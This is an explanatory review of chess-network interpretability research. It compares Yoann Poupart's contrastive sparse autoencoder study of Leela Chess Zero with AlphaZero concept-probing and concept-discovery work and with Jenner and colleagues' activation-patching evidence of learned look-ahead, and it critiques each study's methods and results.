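# Yoann Poupart's chess interpretability research compared with related studies

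## Poupart's method for comparing good and bad lines of play

Chess interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks that play chess. The strongest networks learned mostly by playing against themselves, so no programmer wrote their chess knowledge. Researchers want to know what such a network represents about a position, and whether it plans ahead or picks moves by recognising patterns in the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ask whether networks learn procedures such as look-ahead or rely on many simple rules of thumb. Look-ahead here means that the network itself, in a single pass, uses information about future moves to choose the current one.

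Yoann Poupart, a researcher at ENS Lyon and then at LIP6, Sorbonne University's computer science laboratory, studied planning in chess-playing networks by comparing lines of play, which are sequences of moves from a starting position. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), he argues that most interpretability methods are poorly suited to studying planning because they examine one position at a time, while planning unfolds over several moves. His method looks for what a network represents in better lines of play but not in worse ones, or the reverse. Poupart presented the work at a workshop of ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. A later paper, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), lists it alongside studies that found human chess concepts in the program AlphaZero, taught AlphaZero's own concepts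 to people, and recovered the locations of pieces from a network's inner layers.

### The network and the tools for reading it

Poupart studied Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. Leela combines a neural network with tree search. The network takes in a position and produces a policy, which is a list of probabilities for the next move, and an estimate of who will win. Tree search runs outside the network and tries out sequences of moves. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the search uses the policy to guide which moves it explores and the network's estimate of the result to judge the positions it reaches.

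Search also shapes the network's policy during training. Leela plays games against itself using search, and training then shifts the policy towards the moves that search favoured. This makes it harder to tell whether the network itself plans, because a good move from the network alone could come from look-ahead or from a memory of what search tended to select in similar positions.

Leela's newer networks are transformers, the design behind most language models. Poupart used an older convolutional type, which processes the board much as an image-recognition network processes a picture. Its input is a stack of 112 eight-by-eight grids, which encode the current position, the seven before it and details such as castling rights. Its policy output covers 1,858 possible moves. Between input and output, each layer computes a set of numbers for every square of the board. These numbers are called activations,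 and all the studies compared here analyze them.

In this literature, a concept is a property of a position or line of play that a network's activations may represent, such as a threat to a rook. One way to look for a concept is to train a simple model called a linear probe. A researcher labels many positions, for example by whether the king is in check, and fits a weighted sum of the activations to the labels. If the probe does well on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read. In a blog post, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Poupart warns that a more complicated probe may learn correlations in the data that have little to do with the network. He recommends controls, such as running the same probe on a network with random weights.

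Probes need labels, so they can only find concepts that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that works without labels, reconstructing activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. According to an explainer by Google PAIR, a research group at Google, an encoder turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, one for each feature, a penalty keeps most of them at zero, and a decoder uses the list to approximate the original activations. The list is longer because networks may represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers then examine the chess positions where a feature is most active and try to identify what they have in common.

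Both tools show at most that information is present. To test whether the network uses it, researchers use interventions, in which they change activations and see whether the output changes. In one common version, they run the network on two slightly different positions, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the preferred move changes.

### How the contrastive autoencoder works

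Poupart introduces the contrastive sparse autoencoder (CSAE), a modified SAE trained on pairs of positions, one from a better line of play and one from a worse line.

Each pair begins with one starting position, *s₀*. From there Poupart follows two lines and takes a position *t* moves along each: *s⁺* from the better line and *s⁻* from the worse one. (One figure caption in the paper has the plus and minus signs the other way round, apparently by mistake.) He generated both lines from the network's own policy, so "better" means better by the network's lights, and the pairing builds on the "dynamic concepts" of Lisa Schut and colleagues. He then joins the activations for the starting position to the activations for each later position:

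h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s⁺)]  and  h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s⁻)]

The CSAE processes the board one square at a time. For each square, it reconstructs 256 numbers from the layer, 128 from the starting position and 128 from the later one.

The next step is ordinary SAE training. The encoder computes a list of feature values *f* from *h*, setting negative values to zero, and the decoder computes a reconstruction *ĥ* from *f*. Training minimises the SAE loss:

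‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The right-hand term adds up the feature values to penalize every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a plain sum, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without activating fewer features, by making all its feature values tiny and compensating with very large dictionary entries. Poupart prevents this by multiplying each feature's value by the length of its dictionary entry before adding up the results.

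What makes the autoencoder contrastive is a division of the dictionary into two parts. The c-features should capture what is common to both lines, chiefly the starting position, which appears in *h⁺* and *h⁻* alike. The d-features should capture what differs between them. A contrastive loss enforces the split:

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ‖·‖₁ means adding up the absolute values. Suppose a tiny dictionary has two c-features and three d-features, and that one pair of positions gives these values:

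| | Better line | Worse line | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-features | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| d-features | (1, 0, 0.5) | (0, 2, 0.4) | 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The total penalty is 0.7. The first c-feature contributes 0.5, because it should have the same value in both lines but is 2 in one and 1.5 in the other. The last d-feature contributes the remaining 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), because it is active in both lines. The other two d-features add nothing, because each is active in only one line. Training would push the two c-values closer together and push the last d-feature towards zero in at least one line.

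Poupart adds two further terms. The first trains the c-features alone to reconstruct the activations of the starting position, so that information about *s₀* is concentrated in them. The second trains a small classifier to predict from the d-features which line they came from, using a cross-entropy loss that penalizes confident wrong answers most.

The method's success depends heavily on how well the classifier works, because only the classifier term pushes the d-features towards differences that go with quality. The contrastive loss alone separates any difference between two positions, whether or not it has anything to do with good play. Several moves down two diverging lines, a knight will stand on different squares and different pawns will be missing. A d-feature for "knight on f5" would satisfy the loss perfectly. It could even be active for the better line in one pair and the worse line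 in the next, since the loss only penalizes activity on both sides of the same pair.

### Training data and the resulting dictionary

Poupart took the positions from about 20,000 games in the archives of TCEC, a championship for chess engines. He kept only positions that came after the engines had left their prepared openings and at least 20 moves had passed, counting each player's turn as a move. He then drew 200,000 random starting positions for training and 20,000 for testing. He describes choosing positions at random rather than whole games, so the two sets may include positions from the same game.

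The dictionary has 2,048 features for the 256 activations. On average, about 73 of them (roughly 3.5%) are active at once. The reconstruction has an R² of 0.81, so it accounts for 81% of the variation in the activations. Anything the network represents in the remaining 19% will not appear in the dictionary. Results on the validation data were almost identical to those on the training data.

The split between c- and d-features was also incomplete. Perfect separation would bring the contrastive loss to zero, but at the end of training it was 10.7, compared with a total of 26.7 for the feature values on a typical input. Much of the dictionary's activity therefore still violated the split, either because c-features had different values in the two lines or because d-features were active in both.

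Poupart also counted how often features were active. Among the c-features, 153 were almost never active (on fewer than 0.1% of inputs), while no d-feature was that rare. Another 58 c-features and 119 d-features were active on more than 10% of inputs, too often to pick out anything specific. He concludes that the c-features had overfitted to particular lines of play and worked somewhat like look-up tables. The contrastive loss may encourage this, because it does not penalise a c-feature that recognises a single starting position and so has the same value on both sides of the pair, even if that feature is useless elsewhere.

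### What the features look like

Poupart interpreted a feature by collecting the squares and positions where it was most active and drawing its values as a heat map on the board. He presents two features in detail and says he cherry-picked them.

One feature appears to concern protection. In the first of two example positions, it was active on the king, on a square where a king is traditionally safe, and along the path between them. In the second, the black king was in serious danger, and Poupart suggests that bringing the queen back might be the safe move. The other feature appears to concern rook threats and was active for both colours. In one position the black rook should move to the highlighted square to give check, and in another the white rook should capture a knight.

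These readings are plausible, and the rook example is encouraging because the highlighted square is where a piece should go next. But each reading rests on two boards chosen from the 16 examples that activated the feature most. Poupart did not measure how often the rook feature was active without a rook threat, or how many rook threats it missed. A feature for "squares that a rook attacks", which would describe the current position and involve no plan, could produce the same two pictures.

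The dictionary also contains features that Poupart calls unwanted. One was mostly active on a1, the lower left corner, whatever was happening in the game. Another was active on almost every square of a position from one line of play and completely inactive on a position he picked arbitrarily for comparison.

Inspecting 2,048 features by hand is slow, so Poupart tried grouping them automatically into a tree. Some clusters appeared, but many features were outliers. The clusters depended on when features were active, and the dictionary entries showed no matching similarity. He offers the tree for browsing the dictionary at a coarser or finer level, but he did not label the groups.

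In one further experiment, Poupart used plain SAEs, without the contrastive part, to compare the layers of a ten-layer network at four stages of its training. Later layers tended to need more active features than earlier ones, and stronger versions of the network tended to need fewer than weaker ones. He suggests that training compresses the representation, perhaps by sharpening the features, but adds that such conclusions need care.

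### Can the features tell better lines from worse ones?

Poupart's central check addresses whether the d-features as a whole capture what makes a line good, which hand-picked examples cannot settle. He trained a linear probe to tell whether activations came from the better or the worse line, giving it the c-features, the d-features or both, and scored it on test data.

| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
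|---|---|---|---|
| c-features | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| d-features | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

Precision is the share of the probe's "better line" answers that were right. Recall is the share of better-line examples that it caught, and the F1 score combines the two. Each pair supplies one position from the better line and one from the worse, so the classes are balanced and guessing would give a precision of about 0.5. With balanced classes, the probe's scores correspond to weak accuracy, roughly 57 correct answers in 100 with the d-features and 54 with the c-features.

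The paper is also inconsistent about which set of features worked better. Poupart writes that the probe performed better with the c-features, but his table shows better results for the d-features on all three measures. If the c-features did work better, then dividing the dictionary failed at its main purpose. The table is more specific and probably more reliable, though nothing else in the paper shows which is correct.

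Even if the table is correct, the result is modest. Training pushed the c-features to have equal values in both lines, and a probe given identical inputs can do no better than chance, so their score of 0.541 is a sign of leakage. The d-features scored only about three points higher, even though they were trained with a classifier for exactly this task.

The low scores have more charitable explanations. If the probe worked square by square, as the CSAE does, it may have had very little information about the quality of a whole line. A network's second choice of move is also often nearly as good as its first, so there may be no large difference to detect. Poupart did not run the same probe on the original activations, which would have shown whether the information was missing from the network or lost in the autoencoder. He also did not include a network with random weights, the control he recommended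 in his blog post later that year.

Poupart also clustered the test examples twice, once by their c-features and once by their d-features, and found that the two groupings were almost unrelated. This suggests that the two parts of the dictionary encode different things. He then used entropy to measure how mixed each cluster was by square, by line of play, and by better versus worse lines. The reported entropy for better versus worse is 2.5 for c-feature clusters and 2.9 for d-feature clusters, which cannot be right, since a two-way split has an entropy of at most 1 bit. The column for lines of play has values of 0.57 and 0.62, so the two column labels were probably swapped. If so, d-feature clusters mixed better and worse lines at least as much as c-feature clusters did. Poupart himself found no clear distinction between the two.

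### Criticisms and stated limitations

The workshop's reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses. Poupart's project page for *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* lists their main objections, including that the probe scores were "barely above threshold levels". They found the training hard to reproduce, in part because the paper did not say clearly which layers it used. They also considered the interpretation of features inadequate and saw no use for the family tree. Perhaps their most serious complaint was that the paper did not compare its method with plain SAEs or other ways of extracting features. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the contrastive loss helps find features that a standard SAE would miss.

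In reply, Poupart said he planned to add a comparison with plain SAEs, describe the features in more detail and study what happens when individual features are removed. His workshop poster reports a test of removing features. He said he had no clear idea how to fix the family tree and might drop it. He left a proper benchmark for feature extraction in chess to future work.

The first limitation Poupart lists is the difficulty of training a good sparse autoencoder, which was still an unsolved problem in 2024. He also doubts that automated methods can replace human judgement in interpreting features, because using a language model would add another black box and chess features may require expert knowledge.

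Two of the limitations concern the contrast between positions. Poupart mostly examined features on one board at a time, although the CSAE processes a starting position and a later one together. He thinks comparing the heat maps of the two boards would be more natural and might reveal concepts he overlooked. Leela's input complicates this comparison because it flips the board when Black is to move. Two similar positions can therefore produce quite different inputs depending on whose turn it is, and a feature may appear to switch on and off from one move to the next. Pairing only positions with the same side to move might avoid this.

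Poupart is also unsure how the choice of lines affected the result. He did not test how far down a line the later position should come, or how many moves the better and worse lines may share before they diverge.

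## Concepts chosen in advance and concepts found in the network

Poupart drew on two studies of concepts in AlphaZero. In one, researchers listed human chess concepts and checked whether the network represented them. In the other, researchers looked for what distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred, without choosing concepts in advance.

### Probing for human concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network that had never seen a human game would still represent chess in terms that people recognise. They thought it sensible to settle this first, because closer study would probably reveal more human concepts if simple probes could detect some in the activations, while AlphaZero's calculations would likely stay opaque even under closer study if the probes found none.

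The researchers defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. "Has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while a score for how freely the pieces can move may take many values. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine whose evaluation formula has separate terms for material, king safety, mobility, threats and space. They added 116 more, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. Code could then label positions automatically, and the researchers took the positions from 100,000 games in a database of human chess.

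The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each with 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. For every concept, every layer and many saved stages of training, McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe:

g(z) = w·z + b

Here *z* is the list of activations, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means minimising

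(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

where *cₙ* is the true value of the concept in position *n*. The λ term pushes most weights to zero, so that the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations. The researchers scored numerical concepts by r², the share of variation that the probe accounts for, and rescaled accuracy on yes-or-no concepts so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

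The pieces on the board already determine whether White can capture a queen, for example, so a network can't add information about this but can only put it into a form that a simple probe can read. To measure how much the network does so, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on its raw input for comparison. They also replaced the concept values with random numbers to check that the probes could not fit arbitrary values. The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), adds a comparison with a network that still had its random starting weights. Such a network spreads the input over more numbers, which may make a concept easier to read even without any training.

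Many concepts passed these tests. The probe for Stockfish's overall score did poorly for the first 16,000 of a million training steps, then improved quickly. By step 64,000 its r² at the tenth layer exceeded 0.75, and it levelled off at around step 128,000. Accuracy in detecting whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept rising through the layers. Stockfish's material score, however, became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such quantities as intermediate results, then discards them or encodes them in a more complicated way. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to read at any layer or stage.

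They also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from a handful of Stockfish's terms. Material and space were the first terms to contribute, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became important only from about 32,000. (The preprint gave 16,000 steps for material's first effect. The earlier figure in the journal version is the point at which material's weight first differed from zero with 95% confidence.) Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results and found much the same order. He attributed the losses of the 16,000-step version to crude handling of material, and those of the 32,000-step version mainly to king safety.

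The probe's largest errors on Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated too highly for White. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network takes the capture into account. Examining a probe's errors can therefore show where a network departs from a predefined concept.

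To look beyond their list, McGrath and colleagues ran a smaller study without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. For each layer, they arranged the activations from 10,000 positions in a table *Z*, with a row for every square of every position and a column for each of the 256 numbers. They then approximated it as

Z ≈ ΩF, with no negative entries in Ω or F

where *F* contains 36 patterns of activation and *Ω* records how strongly each pattern is present on each square. In the first layer, one pattern marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and later layers extended them across the board. Another, in the third layer, appeared to count how many enemy pieces could reach a square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. The technique is a relative of the SAE, but its 36 patterns compress the activations, whereas Poupart's dictionary of 2,048 spreads them out.

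### Searching for concepts that people lack

Finding human concepts in AlphaZero does not show whether the network also encodes knowledge that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to extract such knowledge and teach it to grandmasters. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they argue that most interpretability research tries to fit machine knowledge into existing human knowledge, and so misses what people could learn from it.

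They looked for "dynamic concepts", which motivate a sequence of moves and not just an assessment of one position. From a starting position, AlphaZero's tree search yields the line it chose and others that it considered and rejected. A concept is a direction *v* in a layer's activations, and the product *v·z* measures how strongly a position expresses it. Schut and colleagues solve

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

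where *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are the activations *t* moves into the chosen and the rejected line. The concept must score at least as high along the chosen line at every step, and minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps the direction simple. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality runs the other way. (A vector of zeros satisfies these inequalities too, so a working version has to exclude it, for instance by demanding a margin.) To narrow down the solutions, Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later along the chosen one. They ignored pairs that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

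They focused on positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. They also chose layers where AlphaZero's games seemed to contain something that human games lacked. Near the end of the network's main body, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. A wider variety of board positions does not explain this gap, because the raw inputs spanned nearly the same number of directions (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games).

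This procedure produces many directions, some of which describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters. To test teachability, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, choosing the latest one that agreed with the final network's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it to imitate the final network on some examples and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned more from the concept examples, and after 50 passes through a small set of them it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play.

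Teachability filtering removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the 20% rule, so it may be a poor measure of how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn. The concept examples also improved the student's moves in random positions more than random training did, so part of the benefit may come from well-chosen exercises rather than the specific concept.

The novelty filter compares how well two sets of directions can reconstruct *v*, one set drawn from human games (*uʰ*) and one from AlphaZero's (*uᵃ*):

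novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ, and both sums use the same number of directions. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters. The score measures novelty relative to recorded human games, as AlphaZero's network encodes them, so a grandmaster might still know a concept that passed.

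The last test involved four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
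| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work.

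The improvement is encouraging, but answers were scored against AlphaZero's, and no grandmaster practised on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. They call the study a proof of concept and concede that it is not always clear what the examples of a concept have in common.

### How Poupart chose his lines of play

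Poupart cites McGrath and colleagues for evidence that networks represent chess concepts linearly, which his method assumes. He took the paired lines of play from Schut and colleagues.

Poupart uses those pairs differently. Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept and get one direction across the whole board, while Poupart trained a single dictionary on many positions, one square at a time. A shared dictionary ought to favour features that recur, but he still found look-up-table features, which shows that it did not favour recurring ones strongly enough. Schut and colleagues also require a concept to hold at every step, whereas Poupart's pairs compare the two lines at one depth, so a d-feature can pick up a difference that lasts for only one move.

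The lines themselves came from a simpler source. Leela's real tree search decides which move *a* to explore from a position *s* by looking for the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Q* is the current estimate of how good the move is, *P* is the policy, *N* counts how often the search has already tried a move, and *c* is a constant. As the count for one move grows, the second term shrinks and other moves get their turn. Poupart used a rule without counts:

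U(s,a) = αV(s+a) + βM(s+a) + γP(s,a)

*V* is the network's evaluation of the position after the move. *M* comes from the network's estimate of how many moves remain, and can steer play towards shorter games. The rule uses only raw network outputs, so Poupart could generate lines without building a search tree.

To choose the weights α, β and γ, he played different versions of the rule against the policy alone. He used four networks named after their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength. He labels the results as win rates, but most are negative, so they are presumably net scores, with zero for an even match.

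| Rule (α, β, γ) | Weakest network (1893) | Strongest network (4238) | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation only | −0.18 | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| 1, 0, 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.63 | −0.48 |
| 1, 0, 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.12 | −0.43 | −0.36 |

The rules did better the more weight they gave the policy. None beat the policy on average, but the rule that weighted evaluation and policy equally nearly matched it, and narrowly beat it with the two weaker networks.

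Poupart writes that he used these matches to pick the best strategy, but he does not name the setting he chose. The most likely candidate is the policy alone (α = β = 0), because it won on average and because he says elsewhere in the paper that he focused on the policy. He may instead have used the equal-weight rule. The matches show which rule plays better chess, but not which one produces the most useful pairs for finding concepts.

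For the worse lines, Poupart removed the best move and rescaled the remaining probabilities. If the policy gave three moves 60%, 25% and 15%, the last two would become 62.5% and 37.5%. His wording suggests he did this at every turn. If so, both players avoided their best moves, and one side's mistake could cancel the other's. A "worse" line might then end in a good position for the player who started it. This could be another reason the probe in Poupart's central check could barely distinguish the lines.

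Schut and colleagues use real search trees, so they have better grounds for calling one line worse than another. The search has explored the alternatives, and they can exclude near-ties. Poupart describes no step for doing this. His approach has the advantage of keeping tree search out of the comparison, so any difference he finds comes from the network itself, although search shaped the network during training.

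### New concepts and familiar ones

Poupart lists the discovery of new strategic concepts among his contributions. The two features he presents in detail concern protection and rook threats, which any club player knows. Some of the 2,048 features may well be new to people, but he did not compare features with human games, use them to teach a weaker network, or ask players to learn from them. He therefore has not shown that any of them is new, or that knowing it would improve anyone's play. He already had networks of four strengths, so testing whether the features could help teach a weaker one would have been a natural next step.

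Predefined concepts would not have settled the matter either. McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy for most concepts rose in the early layers and then levelled off or fell, typically after the tenth. They concluded that they had mainly probed the first part of the network, and that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something their list of concepts did not cover. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Low probe accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the network could instead have discarded a familiar concept or encoded it in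 a form that the probe cannot read.

Human concepts are more useful for checking what an unsupervised method finds. Schut and colleagues linked one of their discovered concepts to labelled concepts for gaining space and recapturing pieces, which gives a player at least a starting point for understanding it. Poupart could have compared his rook feature with a coded definition of a rook threat across thousands of positions. Lin and colleagues later checked features against rules in this way. A close match would have supported his reading of the feature, though it would also have shown that the concept was not new.

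## Planning across lines of play and look-ahead inside the network

Poupart fed positions from later in a line of play into his network and compared the activations. Jenner and colleagues gave their network only the current position and asked whether its activations already represented future moves. Both projects concern planning, but they looked for different kinds of evidence, so the results of one don't confirm those of the other.

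Suppose a CSAE feature is active several moves into the better line, on a square where a rook can give check. The network receives that later position as input, so it can represent the threat without looking ahead. The feature would be evidence of look-ahead only if it were already active when the network was given just the position at the start of the line, and if the network used the feature to choose a move.

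The CSAE's design makes such a feature hard to find. Any look-ahead the network does at the starting position is part of *h(s₀)*, which both members of a pair share, so training pushes it towards the c-features. The d-features can differ between the two lines only because the later positions differ.

Poupart describes his work as interpreting the network "in combination with the tree search algorithm", so a plan in his sense is a line that the whole agent might follow, while Jenner and colleagues left tree search out. The two preprints appeared in June 2024, too close together for either to build on the other.

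Jenner and colleagues used a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Unlike Poupart's convolutional network, it has attention heads, which can move information between any two squares. Researchers can cut these links one at a time.

### Choosing puzzles that call for look-ahead

Many chess positions need no calculation, so Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with the best line for both sides, which is at least three moves long. The solver plays the first and third moves, and the opponent plays the second.

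They then filtered the puzzles with the help of a much weaker Leela network, which has only 390,000 parameters:

- They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave any of the player's moves more than 10% probability, since simple rules of thumb might find such a move.
- They discarded it if the full network gave any of the player's moves less than 50%, since a network that misses the solution has no reason to represent it.
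- They discarded it if the weak network gave the opponent's reply less than 50%. This left puzzles with one obvious reply, and so with one third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained after filtering. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Most of the effects are weaker in the remaining 17%.

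### Patching activations one square at a time

The main experiment was an intervention called activation patching, which went as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the winning move.
2. Make a "corrupted" copy of the position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece.
3. Run the network on the copy and store its activations.
4. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with the stored ones.
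5. Let the remaining layers finish and measure how far the winning move has fallen.
6. Repeat for every square and layer.

If the winning move becomes much less likely, the replaced activations held information the network needed. The corruption must be subtle to reveal anything about look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues required it to push the full network's probability for the winning move below 10% while barely affecting the weak network's. An enemy pawn that simply attacks g6 would usually fail this test because it would affect both networks.

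In the early layers, the square with the altered piece mattered most because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the target square of the first move mattered most because Leela computes a move's probability from the activations on its start and target squares. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was often the target of the third move, such as h4 in the example.

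Jenner and colleagues measured effects in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, so a drop of 1.88 gives

p / (1 − p) = e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, and so p ≈ 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 13%

For comparison, they took the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle (excluding the altered square and the first move's target). This averaged only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because the square with the largest effect could differ from puzzle to puzzle.

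The opponent's move left no similar trace, even when it landed on a separate square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. They are not sure of either explanation.

### From the third move back to the first

Information about the third move can affect the choice of first move only if it reaches the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the attention heads one by one, and the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. For each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, an attention head computes a weight that sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was for passing information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

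Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would turn a 50% probability into 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. This is precise evidence of a route from a future move to the present one, but because the effect was this strong in only about a tenth of puzzles, there may be other routes. When the first two moves landed on different squares, the other 4,095 weights mattered more than that one, so the head may do something else in those positions.

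Jenner and colleagues also studied what happens after the third move. They identified 78 of the network's 360 heads that link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its target square, except back to the rook's starting square. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking a random square or the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece would do after reaching its target square.

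Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target square. The probe receives the first move's target *t* and scores every square *y* by

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t)

where *h* stands for a square's activations and *U* and *V* are tables of learned weights. This copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe was right for 92% of test puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. Poupart's probe scores of around 0.57 are not comparable, because his probe had to judge the quality of a line and not identify a move.

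In a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that the probe alone would be suggestive but hard to interpret. He considered the interventions more robust, although linking them to look-ahead takes more argument. His team also tried subtracting the probe's direction from the activations. This often hurt the network's play, but so did random changes. They had no result in which adding a direction made the network switch to a move they had picked. Such a result would have been stronger evidence that the probe had found the representation the network uses.

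The effects were also uneven. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed none, even after filtering. In a post about the paper, he added that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though he had not tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that Leela looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but not how much of its strength depends on doing so. They also do not fully explain the algorithm. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* addresses this gap by tracing pathways from a position to a chosen move.

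### Look-ahead, search and memorised patterns

Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search. Look-ahead requires considering only one line of future moves, whereas search also requires comparing several. A network could consider one promising line, find a flaw in it and fall back on a safe move by rule of thumb, which would be look-ahead without search. The paper's evidence supports only look-ahead, because the filtering left a single clearly best line in every puzzle.

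One critic commenting under the post questioned even that. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 tends to win when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn exceptions, such as an enemy bishop that can drop back and block the check. Such a network would need information about h4, because the pattern fails if the rook cannot safely go there. Patching h4 would therefore hurt its play even if it had only memorised a complicated pattern. On this view, the interventions show which information the network needs but cannot show whether it has a general procedure for working through moves.

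Jenner replied that a continuous range runs from patterns tied to particular squares to a fully general algorithm, and he guessed that Leela lies somewhere in the middle. He cited the attention heads as evidence that many different positions share mechanisms. This reasonably answers the claim that Leela memorises each tactic separately, but Jenner conceded that the experiments do not show how well the mechanism would handle a tactic missing from the training data.

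The critic later tested the network on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. The network found the first move in slightly more than half of 1,895 problems with one winning move. It solved deeper checkmates more often than shallow ones, the opposite of what one would expect from a player who calculates. It estimated its chance of winning at about 40% in the checkmates it solved and 30% in those it missed. A player who had seen a forced mate would be nearly certain of winning. The critic concluded that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of the network's skill.

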